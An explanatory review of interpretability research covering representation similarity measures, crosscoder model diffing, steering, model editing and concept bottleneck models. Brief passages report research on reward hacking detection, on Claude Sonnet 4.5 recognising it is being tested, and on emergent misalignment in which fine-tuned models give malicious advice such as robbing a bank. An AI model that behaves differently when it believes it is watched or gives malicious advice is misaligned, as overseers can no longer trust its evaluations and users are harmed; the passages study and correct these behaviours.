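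Klabunde, Wald and colleagues built a much larger test in 2024, the ReSi benchmark. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in the networks' accuracy or outputs. Three rely on differences in training. In one of these, each group of networks is trained on data with a different share of random labels. A measure should give two networks from the same group a higher similarity score than two from different groups. The last test checks whether a measure gives lower similarity scores to layers that are further apart. No measure was best on every test, and the ranking changed with the type of data. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reached the same conclusion from earlier and smaller tests.

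Model stitching tests compatibility more directly. Researchers run the first layers of one network, pass the activations through a trained linear map, and feed the result into the later layers of another network. If the combined network performs well, the second network can use the first one's representation. As with probes, good performance partly reflects what the map has learned and doesn't show that the two networks originally worked in the same way.

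### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim based on similarity scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, tasks and even kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at a similar representation.

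Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, take its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and compute the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\,\right|.$$

With $k=1$, networks A and B in the example score 1. A and C score 0, because the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in A but the car in C.

Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks were more alike by this measure. Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, using photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. For each photograph, they checked whether the photographs nearest to it in the image model matched the captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the image models. They also cite stitching experiments and "Rosetta neurons", which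 respond to the same patterns in several image models.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Larger models can also express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one.

The overlap itself was low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 with $k=10$ for one pair of models on 1,024 photographs and captions. This means the two models share an average of 1.35 of each input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

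### The re-examination in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger models can score as more similar when they aren't. The first is width. On $n$ inputs, two unrelated representations with effective dimensions $D_A$ and $D_B$ have an average CKA of $\sqrt{D_A D_B}/(n-1)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.10 if both have 100 effective dimensions and 0.29 if both have 300. The second is depth. Researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

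To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of photographs and captions many times and find the best score over all layers for each shuffle. If $\tau$ is a value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw CKA of 0.4 with $\tau = 0.3$ becomes 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

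Three other papers from 2026 dispute how to read these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA differs from neighbour overlap both in being global and in depending on exact distances. The paper separates these two properties with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The trees of better models shared more links even after calibration, so the paper concludes that agreement on structure is global too. But giving less weight to shared links whose lengths differed weakened the trend for both trees and neighbours.

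*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing the trees mostly compares local structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. The tree score therefore measures mostly the same thing as neighbour overlap with $k=1$.

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The threshold $\tau$ depends mainly on the layers with the largest number of effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that produced the best real score. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, and kept Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the trend kept its original direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear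 whether the overall arrangement converges.

Koepke and colleagues question the agreement on neighbours. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among so many photographs, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between models for the same kind of input stayed stable, so a larger collection does not automatically lower it. The overlap between image and language models also stayed stable when $k$ grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The two kinds of model thus seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues add that the overlap rises with better language models but levels off for recent ones.

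The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. Better image and language models are more alike in which broad kinds of things they group together. This similarity gives little reason to expect that a specific direction found in one model will have a counterpart in another.

### Model diffing: what did fine-tuning change?

A similarity score is even less informative for a base model and its fine-tuned version. The two are usually very similar, so the interesting question is which features differ. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

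Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads both models' activations for the same token and produces one list of entry activations $f_i$. Each entry has two directions, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$, which rebuild the activations of the base model and of the version fine-tuned for chat. Training minimises

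$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

If an entry's base direction has a length near zero, the entry appears to describe something that only the chat model represents, so it may seem to be a feature created by fine-tuning.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many of these entries were not new. The penalty can make entries falsely appear new in two ways.

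The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $f_i = 1$. Giving the entry a base direction of length 0.2 removes a squared error of 0.04 but adds a penalty of 0.08. Any shorter nonzero length also adds more penalty than the error it removes. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and a feature that fine-tuning only strengthened looks new.

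The second is decoupling, in which an unchanged feature appears as one that fine-tuning removed and another that it added. This can happen because the loss doesn't favor a shared entry over two separate ones. If a feature has strength 1 in both models, a single shared entry has a penalty of $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry that activate on the same inputs have the same total penalty, $\lambda + \lambda = 2\lambda$, and rebuild both activations equally well.

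Minder and colleagues detect these errors by measuring how much each supposedly new entry helps to explain the base model's activations. They also replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active entries. The limit doesn't shrink directions, and it favours a shared entry because that counts as one entry rather than two. This change greatly reduced the number of false entries. The remaining chat-specific entries included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, and interventions confirmed that they affected the model's behaviour.

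Subtracting one model's activations from the other's is sometimes enough to reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. In a second 2025 paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues averaged this difference over the first few tokens of unrelated text. Steering with the average produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. The traces were much weaker when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary pretraining text. Models trained on one narrow topic, which researchers often use to test interpretability methods, may therefore be unusually easy to interpret.

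### Large does not mean important

CKA, RSA and principal component analysis give more weight to properties that take up more variance. This would be harmless if a property's variance reflected how much the network relied on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the source of the earlier example of a network with one easy and one hard property.

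The properties played matching roles in the task by design, and the networks learned all of them equally well. Simple properties still tended to account for more of the variance in the networks' representations than complex ones, and properties learned early more than those learned late. Transformers that had to output several properties in sequence also tended to represent those they output earlier more strongly. The size of these biases varied with the architecture, the optimiser and how the network was trained.

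The CKA formula shows how much unequal variance can distort a comparison. Suppose two independent properties, one easy and one hard, lie along perpendicular directions, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one in network P.

| Network compared with P | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Represents only the easy property | $10/\sqrt{101} = 0.995$ |
| Represents both, with the variances reversed | $20/101 = 0.20$ |
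| Represents only the hard property | $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.10$ |

The first network looks almost identical to P even though it can't do half of what P does, while the second has the same information as P but looks very different. Lampinen and colleagues show in *Representation biases* that RSA and linear regression can mislead in the same way. A high score in a comparison between a network and a brain may also come mostly from the simple properties that both represent strongly.

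The same bias could affect the evidence for convergence. Distances between inputs depend mostly on high-variance properties, so nearest neighbours do too. If broad categories are easier to learn than fine distinctions, inputs could have similar nearest neighbours in two models mainly because both models represent those categories strongly. This would fit Koepke and colleagues' results.

Giving every direction equal variance doesn't solve the problem, because it also amplifies directions that contain only noise. To find out whether two networks share a particular ability, it is safer to look for the relevant property in both with probes and interventions than to infer it from a general similarity score. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses CKA only to describe the overall geometry of embeddings, not as evidence that two models can do the same tasks.

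## Can findings about representations repair a trained network?

Researchers can use what they learn about a representation to repair a network by correcting its training data, changing its activations while it runs, or changing its weights. A repair may also cause unintended changes in other behaviour, so researchers need to test more than the original fault.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

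Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language, such as Russian or Arabic, to a message written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the cause with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. But the descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

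They then counted the languages named in descriptions from five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the language of the eventual answer appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote in it, while other foreign languages almost never did. According to the descriptions, the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker.

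This pointed to a specific defect in the data. If somebody translates a Russian prompt into English but leaves the answer in Russian, the only clues to the answer's language are faint traces of Russian in the translated prompt. Training on such pairs would teach a model to look for signs of another native language in English messages. The researchers later found training examples with this defect.

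The match is good evidence for the diagnosis because the descriptions pointed to the defect before anyone found it. The decisive test is to retrain the network without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops. An advantage of correcting the data is that it doesn't require knowing where in the network the behavior is located.

### Cues that an image model should ignore

An image classifier can get the right answer from a cue that has nothing to do with the task, like the logo that helped CLIP to match garbage trucks. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which finds such cues without anyone having to inspect thousands of attribution maps one by one:

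1. Compute an attribution map for each of many images, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink each map to a coarse grid by adding up the scores in each cell.
3. Group similar maps into clusters.
4. Look at the images in each cluster.

If most heatmaps for "horse" highlight the animal but one cluster of heatmaps highlights a corner of the photograph, a person can check what is in that corner. In the best-known case, the corner contained a copyright tag.

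*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used SpRAy on larger datasets and added two corrections. Both start with a direction $v$ of length 1 for the cue, found with a linear classifier as in TCAV. One correction suppresses the cue while the network runs. If $m$ is the average projection onto $v$ for images without the cue, it replaces an activation $h$ by

$$h' = h + (m - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

An activation that projects to 5 when the average is 1 therefore loses $4v$. The other correction instead adds the cue's direction to every image's activation during further training, so the cue no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

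Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, compared these corrections with "right for the right reasons" (RRR), which penalises the network during further training if its output is sensitive to pixels in the cue's region. One of their tests used photographs of skin lesions, with a piece of text stamped on some training images of a single class. They retrained only the last layers and measured accuracy, in per cent, on the original test images and on copies with the text on every image:

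| Correction | ResNet-18, original | ResNet-18, text on all | EfficientNet-B0, original | EfficientNet-B0, text on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 35.6 | 90.8 | 30.2 |
| Suppress the direction | 89.1 | 34.4 | 90.5 | 29.8 |
| Train with the direction added | 88.9 | 45.3 | 87.3 | 79.4 |
| RRR | 84.8 | 75.7 | 89.8 | 65.9 |

Suppressing the direction, the most direct use of the finding, did not help. The methods that retrained the network worked much better, but they lowered accuracy on the original images by up to 4.7 points. The best of these methods varied by network. On a third network, VGG-16, even the best correction raised accuracy on the stamped images only from 19.1% to 32.4%, and Pahde and colleagues concluded that retraining the last layers was not enough for that network.

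Anyone judging one of these repairs by attribution maps would have wrongly concluded that it failed. When EfficientNet-B0 was trained with the direction added, the share of attribution on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, while accuracy on the stamped images rose by 49 percentage points. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this kind of training encourages other ways of reaching the answer but doesn't directly penalise use of the cue.

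The gains were smaller for cues that were already in the data. Doctors' skin markers, plasters and rulers appear in many of the photographs, and Pahde and colleagues used RRR to correct VGG-16 for each in turn. On copies with a cue pasted in, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.4% for markers, from 71.5% to 74.5% for plasters and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. On the original images, it fell from 80.1% to 79.9%. A pasted plaster can hide part of the lesion, so even a perfect correction would leave accuracy lower on the copies than on the originals. Correcting for markers also reduced the attribution on plasters from 45.5% to 35.0%, perhaps because the network used overlapping features for both.

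A network can be corrected only after somebody has found the cue. In X-rays of children's hands, a network estimated age partly from the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand. All the hands were scaled to a similar size, so the letter looked larger next to a small child's hand. SpRAy produced no cluster for this cue, but Pahde and colleagues found it by visualising what individual units responded to. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends their procedure by using the cue's direction to search for affected images that the first pass missed, then recomputing the direction with the new labels.

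*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five corrections under harsher conditions, with little data and very few images in which the cue and the class disagreed. Methods based on explanations generally beat the others. However, most corrections need labels for the images, and these were hard to produce with SpRAy when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. Rare exceptions also made it hard to choose settings, because the validation data contained hardly any.

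Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in their comparison and the only one of the five that does not need such labels. It generates altered images that would change the network's decision and adds them to the training data. Bender helped develop this method, so a comparison by another group would be useful. Its success fits the results on skin lesions, where knowing the cue's direction helped mainly when the network could learn from new training signals.

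### Steering with a difference of means

Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. The simplest vector is the difference of means that Goodfire used to detect reward hacking, here taken between text that expresses a concept and text that doesn't. If $w$ is this vector, steering with strength $\alpha$ replaces an activation $h$ by

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

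Suppose one coordinate measures how much a text is about baseball and another how informal it is. The baseball texts give (4, 3) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 4), and the other texts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). Then $w = (4, 3)$, which has length 5. Steering an activation of (1, 1) with $\alpha = 5$ moves it to (5, 4). The answer will be about baseball but also more informal, because the baseball texts happened to be informal.

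*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other ways of getting a concept into a model's answers. It used 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE entries, with 144 training examples for each, and tested the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that ignores the instruction gets 0 even if it expresses the concept strongly. A separate test measured how well the methods detected the concept in a text.

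| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE entry, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE entry, chosen by detection score | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

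Prompting was clearly the best method on the steering test, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Differences of means, probes and ReFT-r1 were about equally good at detection. Simple word counts scored high too, which suggests that the detection test was fairly easy.

Detecting a concept and steering with it needed different directions. The probe detected the concept as well as the difference of means did but was less than half as good at steering. Choosing the SAE entry that best detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

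For example, let $c$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let $n$ be random noise, and let the activation be $(c + n, n)$. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise and leaves $c$. But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the difference of means gives the direction (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction would also lower the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

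### Choosing better dictionary entries

Two replies to the low scores for SAEs concern how to choose the entry. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish entries that respond to certain words in the input from entries that make the model produce certain words. Few entries do both. One entry in Gemma 2 activated on the word "primary", and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. Steering with another made the model write about hair, although the words that activated it were not about hair.

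Arad and colleagues find the second kind by strengthening an entry while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and checking whether the words associated with the entry become more likely. On layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2, keeping only entries that did well on this check raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546, close to LoRA's 0.602. Even the unfiltered score was well above the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had measured, so some of the improvement over their result came from other differences in the set-up. Filtering also drops the concepts whose entries fail the check, whereas LoRA's average covers all the concepts.

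Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched SAE entries to these tags and kept the best matches. Steering with these entries came close to LoRA's published score for several forums but stayed below prompting. The comparison favours the SAE, because the SAE was tested on simple topics for which a good entry exists, while LoRA's score comes from the original 500 concepts. Both replies show that some SAE entries steer well, but someone who starts with a particular concept may still find no such entry.

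Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train these models to follow prompts. They think steering always damages the model in a controlled way and is useful mainly for checking what a feature does.

In May 2026 Anthropic reported another way to predict which features steer a model's output, based on the features they influence in later layers. Two features in one of its models both responded to "green" and favoured words for green. The first fed into features for naming colours, and the second into features for writing colours as computer codes. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the second had no effect. When the model had to give the code for green instead, suppressing the second changed the answer to the code for blue.

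To see how general this was, the researchers built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by predicted effect, with 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 expected from random guessing. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, 0.446 when also given the words each feature promotes, and 0.381 when given the connected features instead of those words. With all three, it scored 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but labelling features from the texts that activate them most, which is the usual method, was hardly better than guessing at predicting their effects.

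### What else steering changes

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and measured a wider range of side effects, including those on mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

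On the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the instruction-following score by 0.11. A-PSR, a recent method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength at every token, raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered the instruction-following score by 0.48. The difference of means raised the concept score by only 0.31, and lowered the instruction-following score by 0.27 and the fluency score by 0.26.

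When Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering usually produced the intended concept about as well as in English. But instruction-following suffered more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods, and fluency suffered more for 9. Checking a steered model only in English could therefore miss much of the damage.

The overall result weights eleven side effects equally, and some steering methods did beat prompting on individual measures. Very weak steering occasionally improved an unrelated score. Reversing the vector removed this improvement or turned it into a loss, so the improvement came from what the direction encodes and not from the disturbance itself.

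These comparisons test whether a method can add a topic to an answer, which a prompt does easily. Steering is more useful where a prompt can't replace it. For example, Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Telling a model that it is not being tested might well make it more suspicious.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car repairs and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

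Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the activations of an SAE with 2.1 million entries before and after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Several of the ten concerned sarcasm. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

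One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Making a malicious character more active is an easy way to produce bad advice about cars, but it also makes the model show the character's other behaviour.

Reversing the misbehaviour took little further training. Thirty-five steps on secure code, with four examples per step, cut the insecure-code model's share of malicious answers to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on good health advice cut it to 0.5%. The tendency to write insecure code was more persistent. The model retrained on health advice still did so more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had also not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

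This repair did not use the SAE, since anyone could have trained the model on good examples. The SAE was more useful as an early warning. The toxic persona entry became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while behavioural tests detected no problem until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues note that their case was favourable, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning had been short.

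Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They found that training on bad advice also weakens features for refusing, showing empathy and acting as an assistant. Strengthening a single one of these was enough to undo most of the misbehaviour after training on bad medical advice:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before (%) | After (%) |
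|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | statements of the assistant's role | 22.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | warnings about safety and consent | 20.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5 | 1.3 |

Steering did not make the models more coherent, and models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. The size of the change in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict how well the feature steered the model. A feature's ability to cause misbehaviour also did not predict its ability to stop it. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the features that induced the most misbehaviour did not reliably correct it. Researchers therefore had to test each candidate feature in the direction they needed.

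Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not make the models coherently misaligned. But when a language model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, fine-tuning on those made up to 10.8% of the models' answers misaligned. Text that strongly activates a feature is therefore related to the fault but may not be the text that causes it. The faulty translations were a more convincing cause of Claude's language switching because their structure explained the behaviour.

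### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If researchers can find the weights that store a fact, it seems natural to edit the fact there. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for these weights with causal tracing:

1. Run a language model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
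3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation put back, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, had a large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall facts, and designed an editing method for them called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats an MLP's output weights $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$, the activation for "Space Needle", into a value $Wk$ that leads to "Seattle". To store a new value $v^*$ that leads to "Paris", ROME changes the weights to

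$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text. Multiplying by $k$ shows that $W'k = v^*$. The matrix $C$ helps to protect keys that are common in other text, but some interference remains. If $C$ is the identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and another subject has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the value for that subject moves by 60% of the intended change. An edit therefore needs tests on similar subjects as well as on rewordings of the fact.

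In 2023, Hase and colleagues edited facts at many different layers and found that the effect causal tracing measured for a given fact and layer barely correlated with the success of the edit. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing had found little effect, so the fact that ROME's edits often worked does not confirm that tracing had found the right place. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for that fact. Tracing helped to predict success in only one of several variants of the editing task, and even there the choice of layer mattered much more.

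A simplified network shows how both results can be true. Suppose the first layer adds the vector $s$ for "Seattle" to the residual stream when it receives "Space Needle", and the third layer adds nothing. Causal tracing correctly identifies the first layer as the source of "Seattle". But we can edit the third layer to add $p - s$ whenever it detects "Space Needle", where $p$ is the vector for "Paris". The stream then contains $s + (p - s) = p$, so the model answers "Paris" even though the first layer still adds $s$.

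Tracing measures which activations carry the fact in the unedited network, but an edit can work at any layer where new weights can change the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the network stored the fact. The practical way to choose a layer is to try edits at several layers on a sample of facts, and count how many edits succeed and how many neighbouring facts they damage.

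## Can networks be built with representations that are easier to explain?

Researchers can also constrain a network's design or training so that people can understand what its parts do. Two mild examples are the β-VAE, which encourages each coordinate to follow one factor, and training an autoencoder with noise and variance scores. Stricter methods fix in advance what each unit must represent or how many connections it may have. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, caution that such models are transparent only to some extent. A network with a layer of named concepts still computes those concepts with an ordinary deep network, so a person cannot follow every step as they could in a decision tree.

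### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first part, $g$, turns an input $x$ into one value for each named concept, and the second part, $f$, predicts the answer from those values alone. To build one from an ordinary network, they resize a layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept's labels. If $y$ is the correct answer and $c_j$ the label for concept $j$, the joint version minimises

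$$\sum_{\text{examples}} \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big) \Big].$$

The first loss penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concepts. In the sequential version, $g$ learns to predict the concepts first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use.

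Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The second was to identify the birds in photographs from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | X-rays: root mean square error | Birds: wrong species (%) |
|---|---|---|
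| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Standard network, concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network, and the sequential one matched it with about a quarter of the data. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it also learned from the concept labels but did not have to use them to predict the answer. The bottleneck models' advantage over this network on X-rays is within the error, and the best bottleneck model's disadvantage on birds grows from 2.4 to 3.7 points.

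Building the concepts in also made them easier to recover. Linear probes on the standard network got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong.

### Correcting one concept

Since the answer depends only on the concept values, a person can change one of them and see the answer change. Suppose, for simplicity, that $f$ is

$$\text{severity} = 0.2 + 0.8 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.6 \times \text{spurs}.$$

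The model scores an X-ray as 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so it predicts a severity of 2.2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are an image artefact and sets their score to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 1.0.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck benefited most when they corrected all ten, because its second part had learned from true concepts.

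Corrections can also fail. With $\lambda = 0.01$ on the X-rays, training put so little weight on the concepts that replacing their predicted values with the true ones slightly increased the error. A unit labelled "bone spurs" may therefore represent something other than what a radiologist means by the term, even when the model's answers are good.

### Leakage

A concept unit usually outputs a probability rather than a yes or no, and the exact value can carry other information. Suppose four patients have no bone spurs. The model gives the two healthy patients a 0.02 probability of spurs and the two with severe arthritis a 0.10 probability. A reader would interpret all four values as "no spurs", but the second part of the network can use a threshold of 0.05 to separate the healthy patients from those with arthritis.

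*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as the information that the soft values $\hat c$ add about the answer once the hard yes-or-no values $c$ are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

In the example, the hard values leave one bit of uncertainty about each patient and the soft values leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

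Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a bottleneck model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The model was still right 69% of the time. Joint training can't explain this, because the part of the model that predicts the concepts was trained without the odd-or-even labels. That part gives a higher probability of "is a 4" to digits that look somewhat like a 4, which helps to tell the remaining digits apart.

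Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. If those two numbers have the same sign, they determine the answer, and if not, both answers are equally likely, so the two signs alone allow an AUROC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two units must also have encoded information about the third number. Adding a free unit for the missing concept did not help, because that unit didn't reliably encode it.

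### How much of the bird accuracy comes from the concepts?

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined what scores on bird photographs, the standard test for these models, mean. The usual labels give every photograph of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote, so a bird with its legs hidden still counts as having black legs. These labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model with 95% concept accuracy on these labels must therefore often be recognising the species and inferring the attributes from it, which reverses the intended order.

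The researchers then trained classifiers on the true attributes of each photograph, without the image. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. This isn't a strict limit on accuracy, because labels from one annotator per photograph are noisy and an image can show finer degrees of an attribute than yes or no. But it is far below the 73% that their jointly trained bottleneck model achieved with the usual labels.

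Concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, go further from the original idea. Saralajew and colleagues' model named 76.9% of species correctly, but a linear classifier that used only its concept scores got 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the difference was 15 points. The vectors contained information that the scores lacked, and a user looking at the scores does not see it. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

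### Remove the leakage or control it?

Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 before the second part uses them stops the extra information from getting through in the bone-spur example. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about simple images. With the usual bird labels, a list of yes-or-no attributes can also be enough to identify the species.

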